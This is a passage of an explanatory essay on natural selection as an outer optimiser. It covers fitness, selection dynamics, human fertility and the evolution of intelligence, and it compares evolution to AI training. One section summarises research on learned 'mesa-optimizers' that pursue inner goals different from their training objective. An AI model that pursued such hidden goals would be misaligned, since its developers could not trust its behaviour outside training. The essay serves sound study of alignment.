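# Evolution as an outer optimiser: what selection for reproduction produced in minds and values, and what it suggests about training AI

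## What does evolution optimise, and in what sense?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that lead to more surviving copies of themselves become more common over generations. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859, and it remains biology's explanation of why living things fit their surroundings so closely. Selection favours variants for the copies they leave, not for any beauty, fairness or happiness they produce. Yet it has produced humans, who practise the violin, argue about justice, give blood to strangers and, in some cases, torture prisoners.

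Biologists and psychologists have long tried to explain how a process that kept only what reproduced could produce minds that care about so much else. More recently, researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have taken up the question. Developers build a modern AI system by running a training procedure that repeatedly changes it to score better on some measure, rather than by writing out its behaviour by hand, and afterwards they have to find out what they have made. Human evolution looks like an earlier case of the same sort of procedure. How far the resemblance holds depends on what selection does, which is more complicated than the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests.

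### Selection, fitness and motive

Selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive. In England, for example, most peppered moths had pale wings, which hid them from birds, until factory soot blackened some cities and dark wings became the better camouflage. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If 1% of the offspring of pale moths live to breed, and each breeding moth has 300 offspring, pale moths have a fitness of three. A gene for dark wings that raises survival to 1.33% has a fitness of four. If the two types start in equal numbers, dark moths will make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

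Fitness is the expected number of surviving copies that a variant leaves, relative to its rivals. It is an expected number because luck also affects survival, so a well-camouflaged moth that dies in a storm was no less fit for it. A variant that leaves two copies on average spreads against a rival that leaves one, but shrinks as a share of the population against a rival that leaves three. *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, shows that only the ratio of the two numbers affects how the variants' proportions change.

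An individual's relatives also carry copies of its genes. A bird that helps its sister raise chicks can spread the genes behind that behaviour without laying an egg. Inclusive fitness therefore adds an individual's effect on its own reproduction to its effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 and derived a rule for when selection favours such help.

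The motives that move a creature to act are distinct from the reasons selection favoured them, which the creature usually doesn't know. Hunger spread because ancestors who felt it ate, survived and bred, but a hungry person wants food and need not think about descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, describe selection as a feedback loop. Inherited features become more common if they promote their own reproduction and rarer if they impede it. Over many rounds, the surviving features come to work together as machinery for solving problems that recurred in the past. This machinery promotes reproduction in conditions similar enough to the ancestral ones, but may not do so in others.

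### How fast a small advantage spreads

How long must conditions last to leave a mark? Take a simple population in which each individual carries one copy of each gene (biologists call it haploid), and a variant whose carriers leave 1% more surviving offspring than the rest. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, because the odds grow by the same factor, 1.01, in every generation. When carriers make up 1% of the population the odds are 1 to 99. When they make up 99% the odds are 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times higher. The number of generations, t, therefore satisfies

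1.01^t = 9,801, so t = ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924.

Dividing ln(9,801) by the advantage itself, 0.01, gives nearly the same answer, 919. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, from a population genetics course, derives this shortcut, which works for any small advantage.

The variant spends half of the 924 generations climbing from 1% to 50%. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency, so starting from one carrier in a million only doubles it. A variant with twice the advantage spreads in half the time. For a virus with a new generation every day, 924 generations take two and a half years. For humans, at 29 years per generation, they take about 27,000 years. Humans also carry two copies of most genes. If people with two copies of the variant have a 1% advantage over people with none, and a single copy gives half the benefit, the time roughly doubles.

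Real advantages can be far larger than 1%. In an example from LibreTexts, a macaque infected with a relative of HIV was given an antiviral drug, and a resistance mutation in the virus went from undetectable to universal in about seven weeks. A variant that lets adults digest milk is absent from central European samples more than 5,000 years old, but its frequency now exceeds 70% in many European populations. An organ or emotion that depends on many variants, most of which had to spread one after another, takes much longer to evolve. Tooby and Cosmides infer that such complex adaptations reflect features of the past that lasted a very long time.

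### Where the word "optimiser" misleads

In the broad sense, an optimiser is any process that searches through possibilities and keeps the ones that score well. Selection is an outer optimiser because it shapes minds from outside, and the score is its outer objective. The label is useful, but picturing selection as an engineer working towards a goal is misleading.

Selection favours whichever existing variants reproduce best at the time, regardless of later effects, so it can leave a population worse off. Sotala borrows an example from an evolution textbook. In a population of fruiting bushes, a few plants evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, leaving the water and nutrients to the tall plants. Once every plant is a tree, each has to put resources into a trunk while being shaded by the others, so it leaves fewer offspring than the bushes used to. Average fitness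 has fallen, even though the fitter variant spread at every step.

This can happen because the value of a trunk depends on how tall the neighbouring trees are. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it also explains why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. A population would usually grow fastest with many females and few males. But where males are scarce, a mother who bears sons has more grandchildren, so genetic variants that make sons more likely spread until males are no longer scarce. The same process corrects a scarcity of females.

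Changing weather adds a further complication, because the variant with the higher average fitness can lose. LibreTexts compares a variant with a fitness of 2 in dry years and 1.16 in wet years with a steady variant that has 1.57 in both. If dry and wet years are equally common, the variable one averages 1.58, but the steady one grows faster over time because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and 2 × 1.16 is less than 1.57 × 1.57.

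Chance also affects which variants spread. The 924-generation calculation starts with a variant that has already begun to spread, but a new variant exists in just one individual, who may die young for unrelated reasons. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that in a haploid population of constant size, a new variant with a small advantage s escapes chance extinction with a probability of about 2s, a result that ICTS derives step by step. With a 1% advantage, about 98 of every 100 such variants disappear. This kind of random change, called genetic drift, can also make useless or mildly harmful variants common, especially in small populations.

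The genes in one body do not all gain from the same outcomes, which complicates any account of what evolution optimises. Biologists say such genes have conflicting "interests", meaning that different outcomes would lead to more copies of each. A male passes his Y chromosome only to sons and his X only to daughters, so a mutation on the X that destroys Y-bearing sperm can spread even if it somewhat reduces the fitness of the animals that carry it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, males with one such mutation have more than 80% daughters when nothing suppresses it. A variant on another chromosome that blocks the effect has since spread through the population.

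People carry similar conflicts. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own genes, which only mothers pass on. Geneticists have traced nearly all the Québécois copies of one mitochondrial mutation, which can blind teenage boys, to a woman who arrived in Quebec City in 1669. Male carriers had 65.3% of the fitness of other men, but the mutation has become slightly more common over 290 years because it did not significantly affect the fitness of the women who transmit it.

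Tooby and Cosmides conclude from such conflicts that a sexually reproducing individual cannot maximise inclusive fitness, because no one set of outcomes is best for all the sets of genes it carries. On their account, only genes, or sets of genes that replicate together, have fitness in the exact sense. People still describe individuals as maximising inclusive fitness because this is usually close to the truth. Most genes on the ordinary chromosomes do well when the individual does well, as LibreTexts notes. Even so, inclusive fitness is only an approximation of evolution's outer objective.

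### Does selection have a fixed target?

Sotala would go further and stop calling fitness the objective at all. In his view, selection favours a trait, and fitness measures how strongly. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The variant for paleness starts at 60% of the gene copies in a population of 100. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and the variant rises to 67.5%. Its fitness is 45 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, against 32.5 for its rival. These figures measure how much the breeder favoured paleness. It would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, because any trait the breeder chose would by definition have ended up with the highest fitness. The same equations apply if hungry birds do the selecting instead of a breeder.

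In nature, the trait that selection favours also keeps changing. Some bacteria evolve a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. While these bacteria are rare, the advantage of having both outweighs the energy needed to make them. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that stop making it do better. When no strain makes the toxin, the antidote wastes energy too, and it disappears. The population is then defenceless, so a strain that makes both can spread again. Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to classify pictures, where the developers hold the criterion constant. He concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children, rather than fitness itself, and they mostly do.

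A commenter on the essay accepted most of its biology but rejected the inference, objecting that the favoured traits are "not drawn from a hat". A breeder picks a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to have the highest fitness. In the wild, the environment comes first and the favoured colour depends on what helps moths survive and breed there, so the commenter considered survival and reproduction closer to the real objective than any colour. The commenter added that training can still shape a mind when the behaviour it favours changes. Early in the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a tactic may beat weak opponents, but it stops earning rewards once opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout, while the bacteria resemble a program that its developers reward for winning, then for losing, then for winning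 again.

The commenter has the better argument about the objective. The rule that the strain leaving more survivors spreads predicts every turn of the toxin cycle, whereas a list of favoured traits has to be rewritten at each turn. Sotala's level of description is more useful for motives, because selection could act only on the dispositions that brains had, and hardly any of those were a wish for fitness itself. Even a shifting objective has lasting effects on these dispositions, since an appetite or fear that once helped its owner reproduce can keep influencing behaviour long after it stops helping. Sotala agreed with this in the exchange, but he disputes that evolution shows behaviour straying drastically from what selection favoured, which bears on what to expect of AI.

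### How training shapes an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large system has billions of parameters, and training usually starts from random values. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. The error might be how badly the network predicted the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, for instance in a game, and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. Gradient descent is the outer optimiser in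 these cases, and the error or the reward is the outer objective.

A trained network may not pursue what it was trained for, and it may pursue nothing at all. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap, which a designer has optimised for keeping water in but which has no goal. A network could likewise be a bundle of rules of thumb. But if it searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some standard of its own, it is an inner optimiser. (They call the training process the "base optimizer" and such a network a "mesa-optimizer".) No programmer writes that inner standard down; it is whatever produced good scores in training. A program that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may be seeking doors or seeking red things, and only a maze with blue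 doors would show which. Their example from nature is human beings, with selection as the outer optimiser and the planning brain as an inner optimiser that places little value on the frequency of its own genes. They add in a footnote that they offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

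## Do people try to maximise their reproductive success?

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that people place little value on the frequency of their own genes. Biologists have argued about this for decades, and the answer depends on whether one looks at what people want, what they do, how many copies of their genes they leave, or how many people are alive.

### Adaptations in a changed world

An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because of what it did for reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that people carry out their adaptations rather than calculate what would raise their fitness. Suppose Susan salts her eggs. Someone who sees her as a fitness-maximiser would ask how the salt increases her number of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what makes salt taste good to people, and how that preference matched the body's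 needs and the supply of salt during the ice ages. They accept that some brain mechanisms pursue immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby, but they argue that none pursues fitness and doubt that any computing system could.

One reason is that the effects of an action on fitness may not show for many generations. All organisms therefore have to rely on imperfect signs of fitness, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) explain in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*.

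For most of human history, sweet food meant ripe fruit or honey, which provided energy to people who were often short of it. The taste for sweetness now also leads people to sweets, fizzy drinks and sucralose. People choose sucralose because it tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, even though the taste evolved because sweet food provided energy. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) points out that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it still helps anyone reproduce.

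Biologists call such a misfit between an old adaptation and new conditions evolutionary mismatch. Symons thinks one changed condition is enough to cause it, even if everything else stays the same. His example is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously damaged their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day to get a supply that lasted 12 hours. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men had more trouble finding wives. This does not puzzle Symons, because evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect smoking to help people reproduce.

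Other biologists gave fitness a more direct role. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) reply that such accounts mistake a description of evolution for a description of the mind. Selection can resemble a search for fitness even if brains search only for other things, such as food or a mate.

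This distinction affects how we would expect people to behave. A chess computer merely carries out instructions too, yet it is useful to describe it as trying to win because it keeps finding good moves in positions that no programmer foresaw. If people aimed at fitness in the same sense, they would find new ways to reproduce when their circumstances changed, just as they find new ways to get food or money.

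### Offers that a fitness-maximiser would accept

People can also examine their own motives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has proposed several thought experiments for this. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does better what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If the change made you less attractive to potential mates, the surgeon would correct for that exactly. A creature that wanted only fitness would accept. Soares would not, and he doubts that people who object do so because they are considering how many offspring they and their relatives will have.

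Suppose your children could move from flesh to silicon, keeping their minds but losing their genomes. If you valued them as carriers of your genes, they would lose almost all their value to you. Soares expects that parents would still love them.

In Soares's most extreme hypothetical offer, you would be killed now and your atoms used to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. By the standard of inclusive fitness, this is close to the best offer anyone could make, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. He says he would accept being replaced in this way by something that pursued his own values, so his objection is not just to dying. Readers who would refuse that too learn less from the example, since they may refuse the first offer only because they want to live. The case of the children avoids this problem because nobody has to die.

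Soares concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because evolution would already have found such a change. The experiments are good evidence about motives, but they don't show whether people with these motives behave much as fitness-maximisers would.

### Do small families pay off in grandchildren?

A low birth rate doesn't by itself show that people are failing to maximise fitness, because fitness also depends on whether their children survive and reproduce. The ornithologist David Lack proposed that the number of eggs a bird lays matches the number of young it can raise, and he tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Kestrels given extra chicks raise more young that season but are less likely to survive to breed again, so they raise fewer over their lifetimes. Parents who stop at two children might likewise end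 up with more descendants than if they had a third.

Modern families are small. Demographers measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition, puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world as a whole has now fallen below replacement, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, but they warn that the gap is only a few hundredths of a child, which is within the margin of error.

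South Korea's total fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the Republic of Korea*, and recovered to 0.80 in 2025, according to the country's statistics portal, KOSIS. At 0.80, each generation would be about 38% as large as the one before. The rate rose further to 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. The statistics ministry attributes the recovery to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more favourable attitudes to having children, as The Korea Times reported in *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

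Contraception can only partly explain why people have small families. For most of human history, wanting sex and becoming attached to the babies that followed were enough to produce descendants. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) lists this among several evolutionary explanations for low birth rates. But birth rates began to fall in France at the start of the 19th century and in most of Europe between 1880 and 1920, long before the pill. Contraception also works only if people choose to use it. Someone trying to maximise their reproductive success might use it to space births so that more children survived, but not to stop at one child when food and medicine were plentiful.

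The remaining possibility is that having fewer children leaves parents with more descendants, because they can spend more on each child, and those children become richer and have larger families of their own. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 1995 with data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If it were true, men with moderate numbers of children should have had the most grandchildren. Instead, men with more children had more grandchildren, even though children from large families had less education and lower incomes.

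*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed Swedish families for longer, tracing almost 14,000 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and all their registered descendants up to 2009. It compared people whose parents had one or two children with people whose parents had seven or more. Those from the small families were more likely to go to university. Their school marks were higher by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary), and their incomes by a fifth. Most of these advantages also reached the cohort's children and grandchildren, in weaker form.

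Restricting family size made descendants richer, but it also left fewer of them and did not make them more successful at reproducing. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and weighted the figure by relatedness (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on). The cohort members with the most children generally scored highest.

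Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude from such studies that modern birth rates are unlikely to maximise fitness. Even where birth and death rates are high, as they were for most of history, parents who have more children usually have more who survive. Some of the studies they review found that children in large families were less likely to survive, but only one of these found that the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children in total.

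To explain why people don't have more children, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* that humans evolved to invest in their own and their children's skills, because hunting and gathering took many years to learn. Among foragers, the wealth that mattered was food. Well-fed women conceived more easily, so success at getting food led to children without anybody planning it. Money and schooling broke this link. Modern economies keep rewarding further education, so parents spend more on each child and want fewer. They also put off the first birth until they have qualifications and a suitable partner, and many then start too late to have as many children as they wanted.

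That last finding counts against the idea that people have lost interest in reproducing. Most people still want children, and many parents make great sacrifices for them, but most people don't want as many as they could raise. Judging by their behaviour, people pursue something that overlaps with fitness, but they give up a good deal of it for education, comfort and status.

### The sperm donor and the parent of two

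The gap looks larger if one counts gene copies. Each child inherits half of a parent's genome, so a parent of two passes on the equivalent of one whole genome, just enough to replace that parent. A sperm donor with 100 children passes on 50. If all these children have two children each, the donor has 200 grandchildren and the parent of two has four. Each grandchild carries a quarter of the grandparent's genome, so the totals are still 50 and one. The donor keeps his fifty-fold lead, although the parent may have spent 20 years raising children and the donor may never have met his own.

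If men wanted to copy their genes as much as they want food, they would be queuing to donate sperm. Britain's national sperm bank had nine donors in 2015, according to *Is “successful” sperm really the measure of a man’s masculinity?* (Glosswitch, 2015). Its chief executive planned to recruit more with advertisements that appealed to male vanity by challenging men to prove their worth. The law accounts for part of the shortage. British sperm banks can't pay donors or promise them anonymity, and they have to limit how much each man donates (BioEdge, 2026). A donor could not expect to father 100 children through a British sperm bank. But a man who cared only about copying his genes would hardly mind losing his anonymity, and he could look for a country with looser rules.

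A few men do try to maximise their reproductive success. Some donate sperm for little or no money, and some have committed crimes to father more children. These cases show that people are capable of pursuing copies of their genes as a goal, but hardly any choose to.

Reproductive success is measured relative to other people, however. In South Korea, where women average 0.80 children, the average person passes on the equivalent of 0.4 of a genome. A parent of two passes on the equivalent of one, two and a half times the average, so an ordinary wish for two children is now a reproductive advantage there.

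### Are eight billion people a success?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks we should judge whether human motives conflict with fitness by looking at the species rather than at individuals. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with a pseudonymous critic, he argues that selection works through many variants, most of which fail, and that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever reproduce. Human brains have been reshaping the world to suit their own motives for thousands of years. In his view, if those motives conflicted badly with fitness, there should be few humans left, but there are more than eight billion. Cannell scores humanity at over 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape species, and concludes that any conflict between human motives and fitness has had little net effect.

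Cannell also answers the thought experiments by pointing out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so a creature that tried to work out how each action would affect its descendants would fail miserably. A brain does better with hunger, lust and love of children, which usually lead to descendants without this calculation. Cannell is right that people can succeed by evolution's standard without thinking about fitness.

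The population figure is weaker evidence, because fitness is relative to rivals and a count of all living humans adds the rivals together. Cannell's critic made the related point that competition among humans and their ancestors was the main force shaping the human brain. The critic added that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that population growth was a side effect.

How successful humans seem also depends on the comparison. They have done far better than chimpanzees, but much less well than they could have with modern food and medicine. Some of the Uppsala parents had seven or more children, on far lower incomes than Swedes have now. The lead over other apes may not last, either. The UN (2024) expects the human population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056. If the whole world then had South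 Korea's 2025 birth rate, a 10,000-fold lead would disappear in about ten generations.

By the end of the debate, the critic agreed that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution isn't the kind of process that has goals. The critic still held that selection strongly favoured one thing and produced minds that try to achieve others, and the evidence on motives and behaviour supports this narrower view. Cannell's figure is compatible with this claim, because it shows that those other aims have so far coincided with an enormous number of human gene copies, even in surroundings very unlike the ancestral ones.

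### Could selection close the gap?

A ten-generation collapse assumes that people's dispositions stay the same, but when birth rates fall, selection can change those dispositions. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2013) models a population in which an environmental change lowers fertility. In the model, genetic differences affect how many children people have under the new conditions, so variants associated with larger families spread and the birth rate rises again.

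A single new variant would do this slowly. If it raised the average family from 2.0 children to 2.2, it would need about 48 generations, or 1,400 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half, even in the simple model with one copy of each gene. In models like the one Collins and Richards used, many relevant variants are already in circulation, so the average can begin to move much sooner.

There is little sign yet that selection is raising birth rates. Collins and Richards suggested that a rise then under way in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery, but the UN reported in 2024 that rates in some countries were even lower than it had expected. South Korea's rate rose from 0.72 to 0.90 in about three years, which is far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. The argument is still plausible over centuries, as long as some of the differences in family size are heritable.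 Selection might spread a stronger wish for children, but it could also spread a dislike of contraception or a tendency to marry young, and people could have any of these traits without caring about their genes.

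## How did selection for reproduction produce general intelligence?

Planning a family or a career requires an ability to reason about situations that none of one's ancestors met. Selection could not have favoured this ability for its future uses. It must have given a net reproductive benefit as it evolved, in ancestors who had neither careers nor contraception, and biologists disagree about how.

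### How biologists measure intelligence in animals

A digging wasp measures a hole before she puts her larva and its prey inside. If she is interrupted, she has to start the whole sequence again, so the behaviour is less clever than it looks. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) contrasts such behaviour with intelligence, which involves acquiring new knowledge, using it in familiar and new situations, and solving unfamiliar problems. Intelligence is general if the same ability helps with many kinds of problem, such as finding a way through a maze and learning which smell means food.

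Researchers measure general intelligence by giving many individuals different tests and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. People tend to, and a statistical method called factor analysis condenses this overlap into one score per person, known as g, which typically accounts for about 40% of the differences in test results. In mice, g usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences in results on tests such as learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding a platform in a water maze. Mice with a high g are also better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the items they know.

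Researchers can compare whole species in the same way. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues collected records of innovation, tool use, deception, learning from others and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the rest. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it.

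Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that g is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of the mind. Test scores might correlate because several separate abilities support one another as an animal grows up. The evidence from apes is also mixed, since g appeared in tests of 99 chimpanzees but not in an earlier analysis of 106. Burkart and colleagues reply that g behaves like a real ability in some respects. For example, training a mouse's working memory raises its g. The objection is a good reason not to picture a single organ of intelligence, but it doesn't explain how selection produced animals that can deal flexibly with new problems.

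### Why high intelligence is rare

If mice have some general intelligence, it is probably widespread among mammals, but few species have much of it. Almost any animal would benefit from a better memory for where it has already looked for food, but brain tissue needs a lot of energy. A kilogram of human brain uses 313 megajoules a year for upkeep, about ten times as much as a kilogram of other body tissue, according to figures from earlier measurements used in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024). In *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) found smaller brains in two families of rodents at high elevations, which fits the idea that animals save energy by having smaller brains where living is hard.

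Large brains also take time to grow. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that human children put so much energy into their brains that their bodies stay smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. A species that loses most of its young to predators cannot sustain such a long childhood.

Fixed responses need less brain tissue than general intelligence does. Insects and fish do some sophisticated things with tiny brains, and birds that store food have excellent memories for places without being unusually clever at other things. A fixed response also works the first time, whereas a learner has to discover what to do and may die before it succeeds. Selection can build a specialised solution when the same problem recurs, as when birds that store food badly die winter after winter. It can't do so for problems that are different each time, as *Brains, innovations,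 tools and cultural transmission* explains. General intelligence should therefore evolve where problems keep changing and solving them adds more to an animal's reproduction than growing and running the necessary brain takes away.

### Food, rivals and teachers

One explanation is that intelligence evolved because food was hard to get. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, and nuts, roots and grubs are difficult to get at. An animal that remembers, plans and invents can collect the extra energy a large brain needs. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent links between brain size and ecology in primates, particularly diet. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 bird species and found that brain size varied with how the birds foraged. Birds with large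 brains also invent new behaviour more often and are more likely to establish themselves in new places.

A second explanation is that other members of the group posed the hardest problems. Rivals can learn to outwit an animal, while its food adapts slowly, if at all. If some individuals become better at deceiving others or forming alliances, the rest benefit from becoming better at detecting it, and this arms race might keep brains growing. Early support came from the finding that primate species living in larger groups tended to have larger brains.

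Later comparisons have been less favourable to the theory. Chambers and colleagues found some evidence linking both social life and diet to brain size in primates, but in birds the links between social life and brain size contradicted the theory's predictions. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports a mixed result in primates. Species that travel farther each day, a sign that food is harder to find, tended to have larger brains. Population density, a sign of how complicated social life is, was linked less strongly to the whole brain but equally strongly to the frontal pole, a region involved in planning and control. Social skill can also evolve without general intelligence. Hyenas handle social problems about as well as the larger monkeys and apes, but there is no evidence that they are unusually clever at anything else.

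These comparisons disagree partly because researchers use different measures of the brain and different sets of species. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reviews 44 such comparisons. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that even a consistent correlation would not establish the cause. Large groups might favour large brains, or brains that grew for other reasons might allow animals to live in large groups.

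The third explanation is that larger brains evolved where animals could learn skills from others. An animal that has to discover everything for itself may never find the right technique, so extra brain tissue may not benefit it. If it can watch a skilled parent, the same tissue reliably produces useful skills, and the benefits of a larger brain are more likely to outweigh its drawbacks. Young orangutans, for instance, avoid objects that they have not seen their mothers or other familiar orangutans handle. Burkart and colleagues favour this explanation because primates and birds that innovate more also tend to learn more from others. It would also explain why only some species evolved large brains, even though nearly all would benefit from being cleverer.

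In humans, the process can reinforce itself. As people accumulate techniques, a brain that can learn more becomes more valuable, and larger brains allow still more techniques to accumulate. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models mathematically how learning from others could drive brain growth in this way. The three explanations are compatible. For example, a child who learns from an aunt how to dig up roots is using a social skill to find food.

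### Models of how the human brain grew

The human brain has roughly tripled in size over the past four million years. Researchers can't rerun that evolution under different ecological or social conditions, so González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy at every age between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to get more energy. She may work against nature, alone or with a partner, or compete, either alone against another individual or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of these challenges to see which mixes produced brains and bodies of human size.

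The best match for humans had 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. These figures are shares of the challenges that individuals face, not of each type's contribution to brain size. In this scenario, only the solitary challenges enlarged the brain. Cooperation made it smaller, because individuals who could rely on a partner's skills did better by investing less in their own. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, the best match was 80% solitary and 20% cooperative. Competition could start an arms race, but it did not lead to stable brains of human size. When rivals became too good at getting energy, individuals did better by reproducing early than by investing in a brain or body.

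In the model, however, hard ecological challenges produced human-sized brains only if highly skilled individuals could still gain a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might create this condition, because a young person surrounded by skilled adults doesn't soon run out of things to learn. That would combine the first and third explanations, although the model doesn't represent culture directly.

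González-Forero's 2024 paper uses the same model to simulate brain evolution. Brains in the model grew from the size of those of australopithecines, early relatives of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, to the size of ours. Selection directly favoured only the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Under the model's conditions, genetic variants that led to more follicles in adulthood also tended to produce larger brains, so brain size increased as a by-product.

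This result depends on how González-Forero set up the model. Every individual has the same chance of survival, and fertility depends only on follicles, so only follicles could be under direct selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". A by-product in this sense can still be useful. The simulated brains supply the skills that bring in energy, and early in the simulation, larger brains raised fitness indirectly. By the end, brains were slightly larger than was best for fitness, but the way bodies develop in the model prevented them from shrinking to the best size. A more realistic model, in which more intelligent individuals are also more likely to survive, might restore direct selection for intelligence.

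The fit to human data is also less impressive than it looks. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come from measurements, but the researchers tuned another ten at least partly to match human growth or adult size. The simulated Neanderthals also reach their full brain size much earlier than the fossils suggest. The model is best read as showing that individual foraging and accumulated skill could have been enough, and that selection need not have favoured a large brain directly.

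### Toddlers and apes

If learning from others was so important, skill at it should appear early in life. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not yet learned to read or count in school. Tests about the physical world included following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. Social tests included copying the solution to a problem, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

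On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%, and chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. If humans just had more general ability, the children should have been ahead in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the main difference at this age lies in the social skills through which children learn their other skills. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the abilities that distinguish people from apes.

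The social tests may exaggerate the gap, because a human experimenter gave them and the apes had to interpret the gestures of another species. The physical tests are also open to doubt. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes, despite having much smaller brains. If the tests can't separate monkeys from apes, they might also miss a difference between apes and children. And the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The comparison between apes and children supports a large human advantage in learning from others, but it can't rule out an advantage in general ability that appears later.

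### Does selection find intelligence easily?

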